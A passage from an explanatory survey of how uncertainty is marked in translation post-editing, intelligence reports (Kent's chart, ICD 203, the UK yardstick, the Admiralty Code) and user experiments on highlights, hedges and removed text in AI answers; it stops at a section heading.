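All the real highlights did better than random ones even when translators couldn't see them, so they did pick out text that needed work. The simpler uncertainty method performed about as well as the specially trained program. In Dutch, the ratios were higher when translators could see the highlights, so the highlights drew their edits towards the marked words.

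Highlights could also make translators careless with the rest of the text, and the study's figures allow a rough check. Dutch translators with highlights changed about 6 to 8 percent of the text outside them, while those without highlights changed 11 to 12 percent of the same text, as one would expect if people took unmarked words to be safe. In Italian the opposite happened. Translators with highlights changed about 8 to 14 percent, and those without changed 3 to 4 percent. Sarti and colleagues wonder whether cultural differences explain the contrast. With three people in each group, the Italians without highlights may also just have been light editors, since they changed only 5 percent of the text overall and their Dutch counterparts changed 14 percent.

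The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as a reversed number or a missing negation. The uncertainty method highlighted all of them in both languages. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these errors than translators without, or at most two or three extra errors per person. This is the study's best evidence that highlights improve a translation. Six other translators per language scored a sample of the edited texts, and the overall differences in quality were small.

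Most of the translators felt that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one described them as "more of an eye distraction". Only one of those given the human highlights found them helpful. They had some reason to complain, because they left at least 63 percent of the highlighted text unchanged in every condition. (This figure is a little too high because it counts letters, and a translator who corrects only the ending of a highlighted word leaves most of its letters alone.) But the planted errors suggest that the highlights helped more than the translators noticed, so a survey of users alone would have missed the benefit.

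Later work has not settled whether highlights are worth the distraction. *TranslationCorrect* (2025) describes an editing tool that marks predicted errors and suggests corrections. In its user study, unpaid participants marked errors by hand in a spreadsheet, using colours for the type of error and bold for major ones, and a standard questionnaire measured their workload. The study tested how tiring it is to mark errors, but not whether the marks lead to better translations.

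In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), post-editors saw several machine translations of a passage, each with a predicted quality score for the whole passage, and picked one to correct. The researchers had feared that post-editors would just take the translation with the highest score, but they often overrode the scores and chose one by a general-purpose language model. The scores were better at finding errors in mediocre translations than at ranking good ones. Based on comments from the French post-editors, the researchers suspect that the scoring program lacked the factual knowledge to judge specialist terms in encyclopedia articles. If so, the scores would be least reliable for specialist terms, which are also the hardest words to check without the original.

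## Likelihood words, confidence levels and source grades in intelligence reports

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told policymakers in a joint estimate that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had supervised the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent. They had all worked on the text and agreed to the wording without noticing that they meant different odds by it.

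Intelligence analysts often have to estimate things that nobody knows, so their reports depend heavily on words such as "probably". When Kent's board estimated whether the Soviet Union would attack, the Soviet leaders themselves might not yet have decided, so the board had no equivalent of the original text that a translator can check.

### Kent's chart

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to assign odds to these words. They first gave each of 11 phrases a number, but soon saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. For their second chart, they started from the numbers and used only five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" meant 50 and "probably not" meant 30, each give or take about 10. "Almost certainly not" meant 7, give or take about 5. A 15 percent chance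 fell between two steps, so it had no phrase.

Kent also wanted writers never to modify the word "possible". They were to save it for an important event whose odds they could not estimate, so that policymakers would know to plan for it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" hinted at odds without stating them. Photo-interpreters, by contrast, wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain".

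Even a reader who knew the chart could get the wrong impression. A 30 percent chance of an attack is alarming, but "an attack is improbable" sounds reassuring, and Kent admitted that a writer would need extra words to prevent this. Combining two such phrases caused another problem. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it is likely" should strictly mean 75 percent of 75 percent, or about 56 percent. Hardly any writer intends that, so Kent wanted readers to ignore the "we believe".

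Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same issue as Kent's article, reported a survey that asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to assign a percentage to each of 41 expressions. Wark counted an expression's meaning as agreed if at least 70 percent of answers fell within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" met this standard, with 90 percent of analysts within ten points of 75. "Serious possibility" did not meet it, with 49 percent of analysts and 55 percent of policy officers within ten points of their group's most common answer. "Possibly", "might" and "could" did not meet it either.

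Wark's test was generous, since two people could differ by 20 points on "probably" and still count as agreeing. The survey may also have overstated support for attaching numbers to words. Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, but Wark suspected that many who disliked the idea had not returned the questionnaire.

### Two official lexicons

Kent's colleagues opposed the chart and stopped him from printing it in every estimate, but American analysts now have to use something very similar. It appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts, describes the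 British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick. The American and British versions are both likelihood lexicons, like the radiologists' list in New York.

| US range | US terms, first set | US terms, second set | UK range | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote | Above 0 to about 5% | Remote chance |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable | About 10–20% | Highly unlikely |
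| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable | About 25–35% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | About 40% to under 50% | Realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable | About 55–75% | Likely or probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable | About 80–90% | Highly likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain | About 95% to under 100% | Almost certain |

The two American sets of terms mean the same thing, but a reader who found both "very likely" and "highly probable" in one report could easily look for a difference. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set and requires those who mix them to include a disclaimer.

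Defence Intelligence, part of the British armed forces, developed the original British yardstick in the early 2000s and uses the current one in public posts about the war in Ukraine. Its *Communicating probability* (2023) explains that the yardstick has gaps between its ranges to avoid a false impression of accuracy. An analyst who puts the chance of an event at 38 percent has to round it to "unlikely" or "realistic possibility". No term covers exactly even odds, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 percent. The American ranges share endpoints, so a 20 percent chance can be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

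The same estimate can also sound different in the two countries. A 40 percent chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. "Realistic possibility" is the kind of modified "possibility" that Kent wanted to ban. The yardstick defines the phrase, but that only helps readers who know the yardstick.

According to PHIA, the British terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Some of the American ranges fit less well. In Wark's survey, the most common figure for "unlikely" was 20 percent, the bottom of today's official range.

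Analysts do not always keep to the lists. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, found that they use a wide variety of expressions, do not use every phrase in the official lexicons, and may use some phrases in unofficial senses. PHIA's common standards allow other wording if analysts state and explain what it means.

### Printed percentages in 1976

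In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began printing percentages beside the judgements in some of its reports. Marchio (2014) describes the change in *If the Weatherman Can*, using declassified memos and interviews. The DIA had already printed Kent's chart inside the covers of its estimates, under a general who had once worked for Kent, but senior Pentagon officials kept complaining about vague language such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the DIA that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could too.

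In the trial, a judgement carried a percentage for its probability and a letter, A, B or C, for the analyst's confidence in the source material. Afterwards the DIA asked 750 readers of its short notices what they thought, and 128 replied. Most favoured the percentages, but they showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the DIA extended the percentages to all major judgements in these notices and dropped the letters.

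The survey is weak evidence that the percentages helped. Five in six readers did not answer, and those who did reported what they liked rather than what they understood. They said the numbers increased their confidence in the DIA's information, which is an improvement only if the numbers were accurate.

The percentages lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years in some form. Marchio has found no document that settles why they ended, but thinks the loss of their backers was among the main reasons. The government committee that had pressed for better treatment of uncertainty closed in 1976. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defense secretary who had pushed hardest for the trial, left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had earlier doubted that analysts could state uncertainties explicitly or that doing so would be useful.

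Demand for numbers outside the Pentagon was also low. For a study published in April 1977, researchers interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence and found little concern about "probably" and "likely", even though interviewees admitted that the words meant different things to different readers. None of them mentioned the experiments with numbers as an example to follow. A year later, however, some Defense Department readers praised the DIA's numbers. Marchio concludes that military readers have generally been keener on percentages than other readers, so a format that suits one group may not suit another.

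### Confidence in a judgement

The letters that the DIA dropped were an early way to mark analytic confidence, which is how well founded a judgement is, not how probable the event is. Suppose two analysts each write that a president has a roughly even chance of re-election. One covers a country where frequent, reliable polls have shown a tie for months. The other covers a closed country with no polls and has no reason to favour either candidate. Both give the same likelihood, but the first analyst can have high confidence in it and the second should have low confidence.

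One more poll would hardly change the first report's estimate, but a single good source could move the second's to 20 or 80 percent. A policymaker may therefore do well to delay a decision about the closed country until more is known.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after assessing the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. According to PHIA, they also add a statement that explains the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. In the second report, that statement might read "We have no polling; access to party officials would increase our confidence." This is more useful than "low confidence" alone because the policymaker learns what to ask for.

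Under ICD 203, analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. A hurried reader could take "We have high confidence that the president will probably win" to mean that the president is almost certain to win. The analyst means that the chance is between 55 and 80 percent, and that the evidence for this estimate is good.

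### Confidence levels without a definition

American agencies reached that rule slowly. A research paper that ODNI released in 2024, with information up to April 2019, traces the history. The agencies' flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes gave confidence levels without explaining what they meant. In 2004 Congress required regular checks on whether reports expressed uncertainty or confidence properly. The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, required analysts to indicate their level of confidence and explain the basis for it.

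However, the 2007 directive did not define the levels. Most agencies adopted high, moderate and low, but disagreed about how to choose between them. All put the quality of the sources first. Some also weighed the number and nature of their assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that someone was deceiving them. Two agencies with the same evidence could therefore give it different ratings, and a reader could not tell whether they disagreed about the evidence or about the meaning of "moderate".

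The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, printed its own definitions in a box in its reports (reproduced in Marchio). High confidence generally means the information is of high quality or the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or analysts have serious concerns about the sources. The box also defines some likelihood phrases that have no number. "Might" means analysts cannot assess the odds. "We cannot rule out" marks an unlikely event whose consequences are serious enough to mention, which makes it more informative than a radiologist's "cannot exclude".

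Senior readers still found the statements confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, instructed analysts to put probability and confidence in separate statements in the Council's reports and the president's daily briefing. The 2015 version of ICD 203 extended this rule to all the agencies, but the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and most reports appeared to use "moderate" by default. The paper that ODNI released is about whether the agencies should improve their guidance, rebuild the idea of confidence levels, replace it or do nothing.

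The paper also dismisses some combinations of likelihood and confidence as nonsense. For example, an analyst forecasts with low confidence that the invented country of Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that low confidence is inconsistent with a 99 percent chance, and criticise official advice to assess likelihood and confidence separately.

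An analyst's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each one is. An analyst at 50 percent can reasonably expect new evidence to move them to either 20 or 80 percent, with equal chances. An analyst at 99 percent should consider a large drop unlikely. Suppose new evidence will either settle the matter at 100 percent or lower the estimate to 60. The chance of the drop must then be 2.5 percent, because 0.025 × 60 + 0.975 × 100 = 99. An analyst who thinks such a drop is more likely than that should have started below 99 percent.

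Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences can leave readers with the false idea that the two are unrelated. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Irwin and Mandel in which both analysts and non-experts treated them as related. Both groups were partly right, but an even chance can go with any level of confidence, as the tied election shows.

### The Admiralty Code

Likelihood words and confidence levels describe an analyst's conclusions. Collectors also grade the raw reports that analysts work from. British naval intelligence developed the usual system, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The source gets a letter from A to F, and the information gets a number from 1 to 6.

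A report gets B5 if it comes from an informant who is usually right but conflicts with everything else the agency knows. A report from a stranger gets F1 if other sources have confirmed it. The grader is supposed to judge the letter and the number independently, because a reliable person can pass on a false rumour and a liar sometimes tells the truth.

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested how 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished a course for intelligence officers understood the grades. The table shows how likely they thought a report was to be true, on average, when they saw only the letter or only the number.

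| Source grade | Average | Information grade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | Not asked | 6: cannot be judged | Not asked |

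The averages form a neat scale, but individual captains' figures varied widely. For "possibly true", they ranged from 40 to 80 percent. Kent had objected to this grade because it put "possibly" in the middle of a scale of odds.

Samet also asked how likely a report with a given letter was to have a given number. Ten of the captains treated the letter and the number as unrelated, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected them to match, so that a B source would most often come with a 2 and a C source with a 3. F means that the source could not be judged, so it is not really a step on the scale, but these captains seem to have read it as close to the worst grade. They thought an F source's information was more likely to be "improbable" (21 percent) than "confirmed" (9 percent).

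People who assign the grades merge them too. In an earlier Army field exercise that Samet describes, matching pairs such as A1 and B2 made up 87 percent of all ratings, and B2 alone 74 percent. Some matching is natural, because good sources tend to supply true information. But when three quarters of the reports have the same grade, the grade does little to help an analyst decide which ones to check. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from the instructors' answer about 15 percent of the time for the source and 49 percent for the information.

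When the letter and the number conflicted, Samet's captains mostly followed the number. On average they gave an E1 report a 75 percent chance of being true and an A5 report a 38 percent chance. A drop of two letters lowered their estimates about as much as a drop of one number. Relying on the number is reasonable if other sources have confirmed the information. But Samet points out that several sources can confirm one another by repeating the same highly improbable story. Grade 1 records corroboration and grades 2 to 5 record plausibility, so no grade fits a report that is corroborated but implausible.

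Twenty-four of the 37 captains said that they could not judge the source and the information independently. Samet suggested replacing the code with a single number for how likely the report was to be true, taking the source into account, and 21 of the captains favoured a single scale of some kind. A single number would be easier to use, but the analyst could no longer see whether the doubt came from the source or the information, which matters if the analyst later learns that the source was lying.

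Kelly and colleagues tested the code again on 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants rated combinations such as A5 and E1 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use the information. How much weight they gave each half of the code depended on the question. For trustworthiness, both groups generally gave the source grade more weight, even though the question was about the information. For accuracy, the analysts rated E1 above A5, but milder conflicts between letter and number made no clear difference. The public answered much as the analysts did, so the analysts' training seems to have had little effect on how they combined the two grades.

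In an earlier study of 57 people, the same research group had reported that analysts gave less consistent answers, when asked twice, if the letter and number conflicted (Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu, 2023). Kelly and colleagues reanalysed the data with a different formula for measuring error, and the effect did not hold up. The original formula tends to produce smaller errors for extreme ratings, which people give mainly when the letter and number agree. Participants in both studies saw the grades without any report attached, so neither study shows how an analyst weighs a grade against what a report says.

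### Do readers follow the published key?

A lexicon fixes what the writer means, but readers may still apply their own definitions. Much of the evidence for this comes from climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as more than 90 percent and "very unlikely" as less than 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some saw only the words, some also had the IPCC's definitions, and others saw a numerical range inside the sentence.

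People who saw only the words tended to choose figures closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, for both "very likely" and "very unlikely" events. Having the key did little to correct this. Printing the numerical range in the sentence brought the answers closer to the IPCC's meaning. Budescu and colleagues (2014) compared words with and without numbers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Adding the numbers again improved the match with the IPCC's definitions, and readers also distinguished the terms more clearly.

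Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with the terms in ICD 203. They divided 924 people into four groups and had them read statements containing the terms. One group had no key, one could click to open the full table, one could see a term's range by moving the mouse over it, and one saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". The share of answers that matched the official meaning was 32 percent without a key and 66 percent with the range in brackets. Neither the clickable table nor the pop-up range made a substantial difference, perhaps because readers had to do something extra to see the numbers. A key on the back page of a printed report is unlikely to help much more than a table one click away.

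The bracketed range therefore roughly doubled the agreement, but the test was easy. A reader who sees "very unlikely (5–20%)" only has to repeat a number from the sentence, and a third of the answers still did not match. Some people may have overlooked the brackets, and others may have answered with their own opinion of the event. An official who believes an invasion will never happen could do the same with a real report.

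Readers may not need words alongside numeric probabilities. Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, as numbers or as both, and measured how well their interpretations agreed with an official scheme. Agreement was better with numbers than with words alone, and adding words to the numbers did not improve it.

These experiments mostly tested ordinary readers, who may never have seen the lexicon. Policymakers who read intelligence every day have more chance to learn it, but Wark's policy officers, who were such readers, usually gave lower figures than the analysts for the same words. None of the experiments tested whether printed ranges lead to better decisions.

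### Objections to numbers

PHIA uses words because a figure such as 55 percent could make a judgement look too precise, when most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. Several DIA analysts made the same objection in the 1970s, warning that a percentage could hide that a forecast was a "hunch". Even supporters of numerical methods at the time conceded that people tend to read too much precision into numbers.

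The objection is fair against a single figure such as "63 percent" but weaker against a range. Under ICD 203, "likely" already means a chance of 55 to 80 percent, so printing "likely (55–80%)" adds no precision and informs readers who don't know the directive. Without the range, each of those readers supplies their own number, as the members of Kent's board did. A range also suits an analyst who can say only that the chance is between 30 and 60 percent, for which neither official lexicon has a term.

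Kent called the opponents of fixed odds "poets" and the supporters "mathematicians". The poets believed that writers speculating about human affairs can convey only a general idea. They valued phrases such as "may well" for a flavour that plain "may" lacks, and argued that many readers were poets too and would miss a carefully defined meaning. Kent admitted that the last point was true, and the readers who ignored a range printed in front of them are evidence for it. But he thought "may well" let analysts hint at odds without taking responsibility for them, since they could claim to have warned of an event if it happened and say they had never called it probable if it didn't.

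Numbers can also lose the warnings that came with them. Kent writes that officials once made analysts produce tables showing how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts feared that someone would separate the tables from the written cautions, so they printed a warning in red across each table. A percentage copied into a slide without its confidence level could mislead in the same way, but the word "likely" would lose its confidence level just as easily.

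Numbers also let people check analysts' accuracy afterwards. Marchio quotes a 2011 report in which the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, argued that analysts cannot evaluate their accuracy over time "without explicit quantifiers". Suppose a team calls 100 events "likely" and 57 happen. Under ICD 203 the team looks well calibrated, because 57 percent is within the official range for "likely". If the analysts had privately put every event at 75 percent, they were overconfident by 18 points, but nobody could tell from their reports.

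The check works only if somebody tracks which judgements prove right. Don Mathis, who wrote DIA notices in the years when the agency printed percentages, told Marchio that the numbers did not always work well, partly because the agency did not do this consistently.

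## Experiments on highlights, hedges and removed passages in AI answers

Intelligence analysts attach one confidence level to a whole judgement, while epigraphers use dots to mark single letters as doubtful. Chatbot designers must also choose how much text each mark of doubt should cover. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three options on 192 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an AI answer. Three groups of 48 saw doubt marked on single words, on steps in the reasoning or on the answer as a whole. A fourth group saw no marks.

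### Words, steps or the whole answer

The answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the eight were right, so anyone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 50 percent. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google in a panel on the same screen. Most had a university degree, and none worked in medicine.

| Doubt shown for | Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Right answers |
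|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plain text | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Single words | Red shading, darker for more doubt | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | Diagram of arguments, each with a percentage | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | Bar with one percentage | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Compared with the group that saw plain text, the group that saw word-level marks agreed with the AI significantly more often, and the other two groups that saw marked text were significantly less confident in their own answers. The differences in how many answers the groups got right were small enough that they could be due to chance.

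Word-level shading made readers more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose from 82.7 to 88.6 percent when the AI was right and from 51.7 to 57.3 percent when it was wrong. The effect on readers' accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. If the AI were right nine times in ten and agreement shifted by the same amounts, readers' accuracy would rise by nearly five points.

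Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking doubt could have the seemingly odd effect of making people agree more because word-level marks reassure readers locally. Most words in a fluent answer are easy for the model to predict, so most of the text has little or no shading, which a reader may take as a sign that the answer is sound. Some participants used the shading as an "attention guide" to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

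The group with the diagram checked less than the group without marks. They searched the web on 24.7 percent of the questions, compared with 34.2 percent, and opened links on 31.8 percent, compared with 55.7 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues regard this as a risk, since people may be using the percentages they were shown as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant skipped the checks because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

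But they searched more often when the AI was wrong, on 33.9 percent of those questions compared with 15.7 percent of the ones it got right. The group without marks searched on about a third of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. In this test, they also accepted wrong answers no more often than that group did. They seem to have saved effort mostly on answers that didn't need checking.

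The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these results, because the method of estimating doubt changed with it. The researchers based the word-level shading on token probabilities. For the whole answer, they asked the model to state a percentage. For the steps, they asked for a percentage for each argument and then adjusted the percentages with a formula. The displays also differed, and a diagram of arguments for and against a claim may change how people think even without percentages. Villavicencio and colleagues reply that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, and that forcing one method on all three would have put some of them at a disadvantage. This is a fair defence of the comparison as a test of three products, but the experiment does not settle whether word-level marks would raise agreement if they came from a better estimate.

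The paper's figures for confidence in the AI also conflict. In the main analysis, the group with the diagram had the lowest average, 3.44 out of 5, and the differences between groups were not significant. In a later, exploratory analysis, the same group had the highest average, 3.52, and the average for the group without marks was 3.24 instead of 3.58. Villavicencio and colleagues use the later figures to argue that the diagram made the AI seem more reliable, but the main analysis does not support that.

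### "I'm not sure, but..."

Villavicencio and colleagues modeled their study on an earlier experiment, which found that a plain hedge made readers more accurate. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 404 online workers in September 2023 and also gave them eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group of 114 had no AI and relied mainly on web searches. The others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, again four right and four wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems". The last group saw no hedges.

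| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had similar effects, but they were not significant. People without the AI still did best, so the hedges mainly reduced the harm the AI had caused. The AI was wrong half the time, which Kim and colleagues caution may have affected their results.

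Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random so that they could compare reactions to the same answer with and without one. The hedges therefore gave no information about which answers were more likely to be wrong, and the gain in accuracy must have come from greater caution in general.

An exploratory breakdown fits this explanation. When the AI was wrong, people in the group without hedges still found the right answer 33.0 percent of the time. In the first-person group, the figure was 52.0 percent for wrong answers with a hedge and 43.6 percent for wrong answers without one. More than half of the improvement thus appeared on answers without a hedge. The impersonal phrase, by contrast, raised accuracy on the wrong answers it was attached to, from 32.8 to 48.0 percent, but on wrong answers without it, people did no better than the group that never saw a hedge.

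The difference may come from how participants interpreted the hedges. About 21 percent of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limits, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as a fact about the AI has a reason to doubt its other answers. The first-person group was also less inclined to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company might see this as a drawback, though participants had good reason to be wary of that particular system.

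Hedging answers at random helps only if the AI is often wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedges do more good than harm only if more than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43 percent. These are rough figures from small subgroups, but they are a reason not to copy the experiment's random hedges into a more accurate system.

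The bar with one percentage in the later experiment also marked the whole answer, yet it neither lowered agreement significantly nor raised accuracy. Several differences could account for this:

- **Wording.** Kim's hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, so readers could hardly miss it. The bar was a separate graphic, and some participants said they did not understand where its figure came from.
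- **Strength.** Kim and colleagues decided how often to hedge. Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own percentages and did not correct them for overconfidence, so wrong answers may have had only a weak warning.
- **Starting point.** Without any marks, people agreed with the AI 81 percent of the time in 2023 but 67 percent in the later experiment. Many of the later participants wrote that they already knew AI makes mistakes, and the search panel sat in front of them. There was less overreliance left to remove.

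The two experiments differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. But the later result weakens the hope that any honest-looking statement of doubt will make readers more careful.

### Hedges that match the model's confidence

A hedge should be more useful if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied this with 301 people and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all since replaced by newer models. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

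The first group of 122 participants saw ordinary explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' token probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, while the participants' estimates were higher for it only 59 to 60 percent of the time. Chance would be 50 percent. UC Irvine (2025), the university behind the study, calls this difference the "discrimination gap". On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated the chance that the AI was right.

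The other 179 people saw explanations rewritten to say that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", each in long, short and bare versions. Readers adjusted their estimates to the wording, as they should. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The detail in a hundred-word explanation can therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at its start.

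Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Each participant had seen strong and weak hedges at every level of confidence. The researchers kept only the estimates made when the hedge matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these data, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the ordinary explanations.

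This is a simulation from existing responses, because nobody in the experiment used a system whose hedges were consistently matched. Over time, real users might learn that "not sure" was a useful warning and follow it more closely, or they might equally stop noticing it.

Matching the hedges improved participants' estimates but not their own choices on the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, participants got 51 percent right, while the model alone got 52 percent. They took the AI's answer 82 percent of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 percent of the time.

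The form of the question probably explains much of the contrast with Kim's result. Doubting a wrong yes-or-no answer can be enough to find the right one, but rejecting one of four options still leaves three. Kim's participants could also search the web, whereas Steyvers and colleagues told theirs to rely on their own knowledge and the AI's response, and most knew little about the subjects. Unless the nurse with the voicemail can ring the caller back, she is in a similar position to Steyvers's participants, because knowing that "50" is doubtful does not tell her the dose.

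### Highlighting errors or removing them

All the marks so far leave the doubtful words in place. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) asked whether readers would be better off not seeing those words. They had 148 IBM employees play journalists and read short biographies by ChatGPT, each followed by a statement to accept or reject. Participants could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. Each of the five displays was tested with 27 to 33 people. The example in the table is based on the paper's sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", in which the move is doubtful.

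| Display | The doubtful words | Trust (1–5) | Right judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Unmarked | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Errors highlighted | In orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct parts highlighted | Unmarked, with the rest in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Errors removed | Replaced by "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Errors made vague | "moving to another country in the 1950s" | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

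Removing the errors or making them vague led to significantly higher trust than any other display. Both also led to more correct judgements, but the difference was significant only against orange highlights, so the experiment does not establish that either one helps people judge better than a plain answer does.

The orange highlights did surprisingly badly. They marked every error and nothing else, so people could have got nearly everything right by rejecting the orange statements and accepting the rest, but they scored only 66 percent. Some may have taken the colour for emphasis, as readers of the King James Version do with its italics, although six people interviewed beforehand had helped to choose orange as a warning colour. Others may have found it strange that a system would mark a mistake without removing it. Do and Geyer cite an earlier study in which programmers wondered "why the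 AI was highlighting its own mistakes". The people who saw orange also opened Wikipedia least often, but that difference was not significant.

The task favoured hiding. If a false statement has been removed from the biography, a participant can reject it because it isn't there. With a plain answer, the participant has to disbelieve something they have just read or look it up. Making false statements easier to reject is a real benefit of removing errors, but it is weak evidence that participants had become better judges of the AI.

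A deployed chatbot could not count on such accurate removals, because human annotators had checked each statement for an existing dataset and the researchers had also corrected the vague versions by hand. On average a biography contained 34 statements, about 15 of them false. Suppose that a program finds 80 percent of the false statements and wrongly flags 10 percent of the true ones. It would delete 12 false statements and two true ones, leaving 20 statements, three of them false. Readers would see no mark on those three, though the text had been checked. If they trusted it as much as Do and Geyer's participants trusted theirs, they might look up too little. With highlights, they could at least still read the two true statements flagged by mistake.

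The experiment measured trust by asking participants how much they agreed with statements that the system seemed able, honest and well-meaning. The higher ratings were deserved in this experiment because the answers contained fewer errors. The experiment did not test imperfect removal, so it could not show whether trust would fall if some errors remained.

The two ways of hiding uncertain text also differ in how visible they are. "[..]" shows where something is missing, but not why. Most of the people interviewed beforehand preferred it to the longer "[text removed due to uncertainty]" because it was less distracting, but a reader who knows "[...]" from quotations could easily think the AI had shortened the text. Vague wording leaves no mark. It resembles closing up the gap in a medical note, which transcriptionists' rules forbid, except that the remaining sentence is meant to be true. Readers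 of vague wording gave the lowest rating for how well they understood when the AI might be wrong (2.97), and readers of orange highlights gave the highest (3.69). The differences on this question were not significant, but they were in the expected direction.

People rated the answers with gaps about as complete as the others. They knew almost nothing about the subjects of the biographies, so they could not tell what had been left out. A patient asking about a drug would probably notice if "[..]" appeared in place of the dose.

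### When a gap looks like a cover-up
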